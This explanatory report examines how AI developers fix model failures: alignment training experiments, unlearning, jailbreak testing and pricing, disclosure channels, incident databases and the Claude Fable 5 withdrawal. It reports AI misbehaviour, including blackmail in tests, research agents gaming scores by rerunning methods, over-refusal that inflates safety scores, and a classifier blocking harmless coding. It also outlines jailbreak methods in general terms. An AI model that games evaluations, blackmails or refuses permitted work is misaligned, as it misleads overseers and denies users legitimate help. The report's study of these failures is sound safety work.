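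The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always behaved well. Misconduct, averaged over three kinds of scenario, fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This matched the earlier improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data, even though the AI in these conversations never has to act. The model also did better on a separate automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misconduct on such audits. The result depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step,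 the misconduct rate was 19%.

In the case of the missed tablets, the first attempt would correspond to thousands of examples in which the chatbot says not to double the dose. The advice data would correspond to conversations that explain how the right response depends on the medicine, the time since the missed dose and the patient's condition. If the pattern holds for medical advice, which nobody has shown, the second set would help more when a patient asks about a late insulin injection.

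Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test a poor measure of how the model behaves elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had changed other parts of the training between those two models, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much overall, but they consider it sensible for narrow problems such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak. A developer therefore has to find out how broad a failure is before choosing how to train against it.

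In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a much larger search for training fixes. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and kept trying for up to two days. They had to improve the model's scores on three to five tests of each failure at once, and never saw a further test that Chen and colleagues held back.

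A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raises a model from 40% to 70% on a test closes half of the gap to 100%. On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the failure in nearly all of the open-ended audits.

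For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the 28 human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The number of tests was critical. When a team of agents had to improve a model's results on only one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three jailbreak tests and 24 agents. Each team improved on its own test, but the average change on the tests it had not seen was close to zero.

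Peng and colleagues' filter did better, stopping most variants after one example of each strategy. The results probably differ because Peng and colleagues altered strategies that the filter had already seen, while the other tests used by Chen and colleagues contained different kinds of attack. The filter's task was also easier, since it only had to recognise an attack, whereas the model had to learn a new way to respond. A developer can reasonably expect one report to help against failures similar to the reported one, but much less against very different ones.

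The two studies' results differ more sharply on what the training examples need to contain. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour alone taught the model little and that the reasons for the behaviour mattered more. Most of the methods in the August study trained the small models on their own answers, selected or labelled by simple rules, yet the gains from the best of these carried over to new tests. Perhaps avoiding failures such as accepting a user's false claim takes less ethical reasoning than handling a blackmail dilemma, or perhaps training against several tests at once provides some of the same breadth as training on reasons. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

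The August study is also weaker on side effects. Its main check for lost skills used a set of maths problems, a test of following instructions and MMLU, the kind of general measures that missed local damage in PatchBench. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the check because its samples were too small to rule out chance. In the single-test jailbreak experiments, Chen and colleagues did check for excessive refusals. This matters because a model can get a high safety score by refusing almost everything. On one test, the methods that failed this check had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed.

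Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the broader concern that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues chose failures with objective tests partly to reduce this risk, so their success is little evidence about failures that nobody can measure yet.

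Chen and colleagues did try the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise that version's score to 65% on an audit covering all ten failures. The released model scores 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the agents were optimising the audit score, so that score can't serve as an independent check. They also didn't test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, as a fix must to reach the next model. There is some encouraging evidence from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that in a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on documents about Anthropic's principles lasted through a later round of safety training.

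By December 2026, Anthropic still did not consider the problem solved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment from inside the company rather than a controlled experiment. But it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and is a reason not to treat that study's best results as typical.

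### Removing the knowledge

For some failures, the developer would prefer a model that is unable to give the harmful answer. Unlearning is meant to produce such a model from one that is already trained. In one common method, further training scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes text on a dangerous subject, so that it answers as if it had never been trained on that subject.

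Removal methods often leave the knowledge in the model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined models treated with a leading removal method. Further training on only 10 examples, none of them about the dangerous subject, restored most of the hazardous capability. Testing the treated model only by asking it questions would have missed this, so a developer that claims to have removed knowledge should also report how much retraining it takes to restore it.

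Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than applying safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

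However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The filtered model is also much smaller than leading commercial models, which might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science. Filtering requires building the model again, so it is too slow to be the first response to a failure in a product people already use.

Developers may be able to keep dangerous knowledge from the public without also withholding it from legitimate researchers, as filtering does. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous uses to particular parts of a model. The developer can switch these parts on or off, so a vetted vaccine laboratory could in principle use the full model while the public uses a restricted one.

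Removal suits failures that depend on specific dangerous knowledge. It would not help with flattery, which is a habit, and it would make the tablet problem worse, since a chatbot without information about doses could not give correct advice about them.

### Weights that anyone can download

All of these remedies work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because an update then reaches every user. Some developers, including Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, also publish model weights that anyone can download and run. Publishing corrected weights doesn't change the copies people already have, and the company usually can't tell who has them.

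A filter doesn't solve this, because it is a separate program that the person running the model can leave out. Account controls don't help either, because people can run the model without an account. The developer can take down the official download page, but copies and modified versions will remain on other sites and private machines. A little further training can sometimes undo even a fix inside the weights.

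The fixes in the August study took about half an hour of training on one chip, which helps a small company that wants to repair an open model it uses. But the company has to hear about the failure and choose to install the repair, and someone who wants the unsafe behaviour won't install it. A developer therefore has to do most of its remediation before it publishes the weights, when it can still decide not to publish them. Open weights do benefit safety research. Canesse and colleagues could test steering, which requires access to a model's internal activity, because the models they used were public.

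### Choosing a remedy for the missed tablets

The table compares the options for a hosted model. The times are rough estimates for failures that the developer can reproduce.

| Remedy | Speed | Coverage of variants | Side effects | Survival into the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Hours to days | Good for close variants, weaker against people who adapt | Blocks harmless requests, especially on nearby subjects | A separate filter can carry over after new tests; one that reads internal activity needs retraining |
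| Further training | Days to weeks | Can be broad with varied examples and tests, poor when aimed at one test | May cause excessive refusals or weaken other skills | Only if the developer includes it in the next model's training |
| Rebuilding without the hazardous data | Months | Good for missing knowledge, unless a user or search tool supplies it | Removes useful knowledge too | Lasts if the next model uses the same filtered data |
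| Withdrawal | Hours | Complete within the withdrawn product or function | Ends all the good uses as well | The failure can return at relaunch |

Suppose the chatbot gets 200,000 questions a week about missed doses and gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers. That is 2,000 bad answers and 198,000 good ones. The developer can have a filter ready in two days. In tests on fresh questions in several languages, the filter catches 90% of the bad answers and blocks 2% of the good ones. Retraining will take four weeks, and the next model is due in six months.

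If the developer waits for the retraining, about 8,000 people will get bad advice in the meantime. With the filter, bad answers fall to 200 a week, but 3,960 people a week who would have had a good answer are told to call a pharmacist instead. The filter blocks about two good answers for each bad one it prevents, which is clearly worthwhile. The developer should install it where it also covers the pharmacy chain's app, and should check whether the blocked questions come mostly from certain patients, such as those taking contraceptive pills.

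Withdrawal would stop the chatbot from answering any questions about missed doses. Compared with the filter, this would block another 200 bad answers a week, but also another 194,040 good ones, or about 970 for each bad answer blocked. For most medicines that is probably too many good answers to lose, because people who get no answer may guess. The loss may well be justified for a drug such as methotrexate, where an accidental overdose can kill. The developer can therefore withdraw the function for a short list of dangerous drugs and use the filter for the rest.

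During the four weeks, the developer trains the model on varied conversations about handling missed doses and tests it on related questions that the training did not cover. If the new version also gives bad advice about late injections, the failure is broader than reported and the training needs more work. If it passes, the developer still has reason to keep the filter for a while, since the filter and the retraining are likely to miss different cases. The developer then has to include both the training examples and the tests in the plan for the next model. Rebuilding the model from filtered data would not make sense in this case.

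If the developer has also published the model's weights, none of these fixes changes the copies that other people are running. The developer can release a corrected version, describe the failure publicly and contact the companies it knows are using the old one. But a clinic that downloaded the model last year and never reads the announcements will keep telling patients to take two tablets.

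## What outside testers and incident records show about recurrence

A patient at that clinic who spots the bad advice will probably complain to the clinic, and the developer may never hear about it. Developers do hear from outsiders who look for failures. Professional testers attack new models and share their findings, independent researchers send in reports, and a few organisations keep public records of AI incidents. All of this is outside evidence about released products, though some of it is much better than the rest.

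### How long experts need to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of testing. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked, but the effort required varied widely. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse, and over seven hours for another model released six months later. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, gave the same timings in his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and called the time needed to break a system a "pretty rough metric".

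The 10-minute attack was already public, so the model's developer had left a known failure open. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack, which suggests that the public ones had stopped working. Both models would fail a standard that requires a fix to cover the whole class of failures, but the later one would pass a standard that covers only reported cases. The institute named neither model and did not say whether the same company made both, so the comparison doesn't show what any particular fix achieved.

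Davies credits the improvement more to companies' work on defences, such as separate classifiers and extra training, than to models becoming smarter. In an attack competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't expect an old failure to disappear just because its next model is more capable.

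Protection also varies by subject and by model. On one model, the institute's testers needed about five hours to break the safeguards on biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed to break the biological misuse safeguards ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 also had different results by subject, catching 94.8% of a deliberately difficult set of biology cases and 80.6% of a similar set on cybersecurity, though the two sets may not be equally hard. A company's claim to have fixed a jailbreak is therefore of little use unless the company specifies which product and subject the fix covers.

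The institute's figures for 2026 are single results rather than another pair. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report that the Malaysian newspaper carried in May, said it took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The results for GPT-5.6 came in July. The institute had often developed its universal jailbreaks for that model within hours, and they appeared to leave the model as good at hacking as it was without them.

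Six hours isn't necessarily worse than seven. The seven-hour figure was for biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute had often found other subjects much easier to break. Six hours may well be an improvement for hacking, but nobody can tell because the results mix different models, subjects and levels of access.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, the testing nonprofit that Gleave runs, estimates how much money it would cost to find a universal jailbreak for each model using FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts on subjects that included biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

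| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. Some of the successful attacks combined pieces that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. The low prices are therefore harder to excuse than if the attacks had been new. If nobody had reported these exact attacks to xAI or Google, the two companies might still meet the narrowest standard for a fix. But they could have learned from failures their competitors had already dealt with.

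The prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert's help raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and warns that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. The prices don't measure severity either, since two models can cost the same to break even if one gives working instructions and the other gives vague or wrong ones. FAR.AI tests models for developers including OpenAI, which made one of the two strongest models, so it helps that the government testers also found large differences between companies.

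FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute found them in every round. Access probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI let the institute read its safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt, none of which real attackers can see. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, the company even switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately.

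The institute's experts could also change their approach after each failure, whereas FAR.AI's toolkit automatically recombined known pieces. The institute's times therefore probably understate how hard a model would be for an outsider to break, and FAR.AI's prices overstate how hard it would be for an expert.

### Why a longer search does not close the failure

Both measures describe the search for a first working attack. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it with almost no time or money until the developer blocks it. The 10-minute attack was quick because someone else had already done the work and published it. Seven hours is also only one working day for one expert, and many criminal groups could afford $14,000.

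Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress over those two years. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A better technique can shorten the break time of a model that hasn't changed. And if attackers and defenders improve together, the break time can hold steady even though the defenses have improved.

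To judge a fix, a tester should repeat the old attack and also spend a fixed amount of effort on new ones, using the same tools as before.

Four private testing organisations worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found before launch. Yet the institute kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had worked to block its earlier ones, so the model could still be jailbroken.

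OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in the model's own resistance, and the classifiers around it add further protection. But OpenAI chose the tests, so repeating the institute's GPT-5.6 testing on Astra, with equal time and access, would be a better check.

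### Where reports to developers stall

The institute deals with the companies directly. Davies told the New York Times that after his team shares a problem, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Most people who discover a flaw don't have this direct contact.

Outside testers can report failures through the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the companies concerned since 1988. In early 2025 it handled two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many companies' chatbots. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) lists eight services affected by the first and seven by the second. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own, but thought the risk was higher because the weakness was so widespread.

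CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the note on 25 April. This gave the companies between 17 and 50 days to respond before the public learned of the problem. In its summary, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the note has entries for seven companies, and only DeepSeek's includes a statement. The other six have the status "Unknown". Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on both lists of affected services. Readers can't tell from the note which companies changed something, what they changed or whether anyone tested the result.

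The report had included what looked like the chatbot's internal settings, but DeepSeek replied on 27 March that the model had made them up, so nothing confidential had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection. CERT Coordination Center staff recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the same note lists it among the services on which that jailbreak worked.

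DeepSeek's distinction makes sense for the question of leaked data, but it also affects what happens to a report, although the harmful answers are the same either way. A security team that accepts a report as a vulnerability usually gives it an owner and a deadline, while a report that counts as an ordinary jailbreak may lead only to a general promise to improve.

Reports sent straight to a company can fare worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, gives for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply. xAI may have acted on the report without answering, but Barton-Cooper couldn't know whether there was a fix to check. Nine months later Grok came last on FAR.AI's leaderboard,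 but that test used a newer model and doesn't show that the same jailbreak still worked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, because a written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. That is plausible, but outsiders would see the same silence from an overworked safety team. Ignoring the email wouldn't necessarily protect a company, since the sender still has a dated copy.

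Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google regards jailbreaks as a problem for long-term research and relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but no acknowledgement and no way to track a report. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee action. Users cannot explain how a jailbreak works through either the button or the form.

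The button may be good enough for a patient reporting bad advice about a tablet, provided somebody reads the reports, but it is a poor way to report a universal jailbreak. Some repairs do take a long time, as Google says, and that is a reason to keep better track of reports, because the same failure will keep occurring until the repair is ready.

### What confidentiality protects

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, which at OpenAI covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

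There are good reasons for some secrecy. If someone publishes a working jailbreak before the company can fix it, anyone can use it. Even after a fix, the details may help people find a variant. OpenAI leaves information out of its public safety reports that could help attackers. Independent testers also withhold details. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks private, and the UK institute doesn't publish the details of its most dangerous test tasks.

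The disagreement is about how much the secrecy should cover and how long it should last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that finders should keep harmful answers and full prompts private, but want them to be able to describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a reasonable deadline has passed. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers, because it is unclear under the current terms whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

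This proposal would also make recurrence easier to detect. Anthropic's bounty terms cover even resolved jailbreaks, so a participant who discovers that one works again can tell Anthropic but may not be free to tell anyone else. The public may therefore not learn that the fix failed.

Anthropic has more open terms for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with the company, and tell other developers. The programme pays nothing, which may put some people off. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

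Finders also have little say over how seriously a company takes a report. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers. In Gleave's experience, these developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act.

Criteria can also change from one model to the next. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI was comparatively unconcerned about jailbreaks that worked only for a single hacking task. For the more capable Astra, OpenAI still prioritizes widely reusable attacks, but it also tracks narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm. That seems sensible for a more dangerous model, but counts of serious jailbreaks in the two models might not be comparable. Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks could help if other developers adopt it.

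### What incident databases record

Incident databases record harm that is already public, so they can pick up failures that no tester looked for. The AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Each entry gathers news reports about one event and names the alleged developer, the organisation using the system and the people harmed.

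The database can link repeats through a category its editors introduced in 2022 for events that share the causes, type of harm and AI system of an incident already listed. This is close to what a study of recurrence needs, but editors have to recognise a common cause from news coverage, which seldom identifies the exact version of a model. They can also attach a company's public response to an entry, but the response doesn't establish that a fix worked.

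In 2023 a New York lawyer suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up, and a Colorado lawyer filed a motion with the same problem that spring. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for the two cases and has added many similar ones since. The entries show that the failure kept happening, but not whether OpenAI changed anything between the first two cases, whether the two lawyers used the same version of the model, or how many other lawyers received genuine citations. So the second case might have followed a failed fix or no fix at all.

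The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) by using AI to process news articles. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) gives an AI-written summary of a product launch, then explains why the monitor included it. The summary mentions recent cyberattacks involving earlier OpenAI tools as background.

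An entry like this can lead a researcher to news about an earlier failure, but it doesn't show that the failure recurred, and it contains no test of whether OpenAI's new safeguards would have stopped it. A tally of all entries on OpenAI and cybersecurity would therefore include a launch among the attacks.

### Why the records give no recurrence rate

The number of database entries about a failure depends on how many people use the system, how often it fails, and how many failures somebody notices and reports, but the databases contain only the final count. Suppose journalists are covering the chatbot's bad advice about missed tablets, and the developer installs a fix that cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. If the chatbot also becomes more popular and the first stories prompt more patients to report bad advice, the number of entries could rise even though the chatbot fails less often.

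| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a week | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Bad answers a week | 2,000 | 400 |
| Bad answers that lead to a database entry | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| New entries a week | 2 | 2 |

The fix has removed 90% of the risk per question, but the database shows no change. A useless fix can also look like a success if journalists lose interest after the first few stories.

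Calculating a recurrence rate also requires knowing how many fixes were made. Thirty recurrences would be alarming after 40 fixes but reassuring after 4,000. However, fixes that hold are rarely reported, and developers don't publish complete lists of their fixes. The rate also depends on how long each fix has been observed, since a fix from last week has had little time to fail.

Developers have much of the missing information, including the number of conversations, the complaints they receive and the dates of their fixes. Outsiders could estimate a recurrence rate without seeing private conversations if developers published totals for each failure mode. New laws that require reports of serious incidents may help regulators, but they won't cover most ordinary failures.

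### Proposals for a shared reporting system

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Finders would use a standard report form, which would make flaws easier to reproduce. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. That promise matters because testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's terms of use. A shared service would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

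Researchers at six American universities put part of this plan into practice in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's process for contacting companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part.

A FLARE-AI report could lead to a public case like VU#667211, with a number and a list of the companies notified. Someone who later saw the same failure could cite that case if they knew about it. But FLARE-AI only handles the report, so any record of the fix still depends on the companies. They may provide little, as in the 2025 note, which has a statement from only one company in seven.

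Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year and grade them against standard criteria. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before the finder could publish. Developers would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long they take to fix.

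The best argument for a clearinghouse is that a single report could reach every company with the same weakness. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share this kind of information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to disclose how much they use it. A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, so a clearinghouse would need strong security and should keep only the details required for testing. It would also do little about companies that refuse to join, and the companies that ignore reports today may be the least willing to join.

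The proposed time-to-fix figure could encourage narrow fixes, because a developer that blocks the reported wording in a day would look better than one that spends a month covering the whole class of attacks. The clearinghouse could avoid this by retesting each fix after 30 days and again on the developer's next model, using both the original attack and new variants. If it published how many fixes it had retested and how many had failed, outsiders could calculate a recurrence rate, which they can't do now.

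## The Claude Fable 5 case, June and July 2026

In June 2026, when no clearinghouse existed, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. Their findings reached the US government, which used export controls to force the model offline. To bring it back, Anthropic had to produce a fix that federal testers would accept.

### Three weeks offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of security partners could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to prevent users from accessing the model's hacking skills.

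That Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got Fable 5 to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, says it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, to test the model.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

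The order was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. A US official later told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising the letter would have this effect, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

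Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the same official's account of the talks. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem and was only refining its changes. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, judged the changes inadequate, and Anthropic made further changes. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

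### What the two sides disagreed about

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks added that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official complained that the company had not taken the request seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch.

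Anthropic argued that there was little to fix. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had been used to find a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop launching new models.

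The two accounts are partly compatible. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports Sacks's allegation that Amodei refused because he did not consider the jailbreak a serious risk, which is close to what Anthropic argued in public. The accounts differ more on whether the government gave the company a fair chance to respond. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. But it also said that evening that it had seen a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed was behind the order, so by then it had something to investigate.

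The best outside evidence about that report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused a direct request to review code for security problems but helped repair the code. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and believes Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at defence.

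Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they described models of this class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Most of them had not read the report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. Anthropic had chosen her, but she said it was not paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026).

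Part of the disagreement is over whether to call the output a test or an exploit, since a script can test a repair by attempting the attack that the repair should stop. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. It still classed the work as routine defence. But Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits, so by that standard the company did have a failure to fix, though perhaps a minor one.

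Anthropic's main evidence that the failure was minor is that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. If a bypass gets a very capable model to do an easy task, weaker models will be able to do that task too. The jailbreak's importance depends on whether it also works for tasks that only the stronger model can do. Nolan reports that an administration official made a similar point to Axios, arguing that other models on the market posed less risk because they had not exceeded Mythos's level of capability. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities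 unique to the stronger model, but its account compares only the outputs in Amazon's report and gives no results for harder targets.

The government has given even less public evidence. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was where the department assessed models. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review, which he said the law did not require.

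Other motives may have played a part. Semafor linked the controls to concerns that a group connected to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House had never raised this. A better classifier would not have resolved those concerns. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic was the real reason. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection.

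### The new classifier

The fix was a safety classifier trained to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 is odd if the reported outputs were the danger. Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so a user may get much the same answer unless that model's own safeguards intervene. The arrangement makes more sense as protection against what Fable 5 might do on harder tasks, which was the officials' concern.

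Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because this praise covers both versions, it doesn't show how much the fix improved them. If the official who spoke to Axios is right, CAISI had also rejected an intermediate version. Outsiders would learn far more from the test results and the standard that Anthropic finally met than from the praise.

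The new classifier inconveniences people writing ordinary software because it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", Anthropic's term for probably harmless requests that it blocks in case some are dangerous.

Moussouris had predicted this. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging is what defenders do every day. Large organisations may get access to Mythos 5, but most of those that need help will not qualify. She also believes other US developers now feel pressure to install oversensitive filters to avoid the same treatment. Falling back to a weaker model is less disruptive than a refusal, but a defender who needs Fable 5's extra ability still loses it.

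### What "over 99%" leaves open

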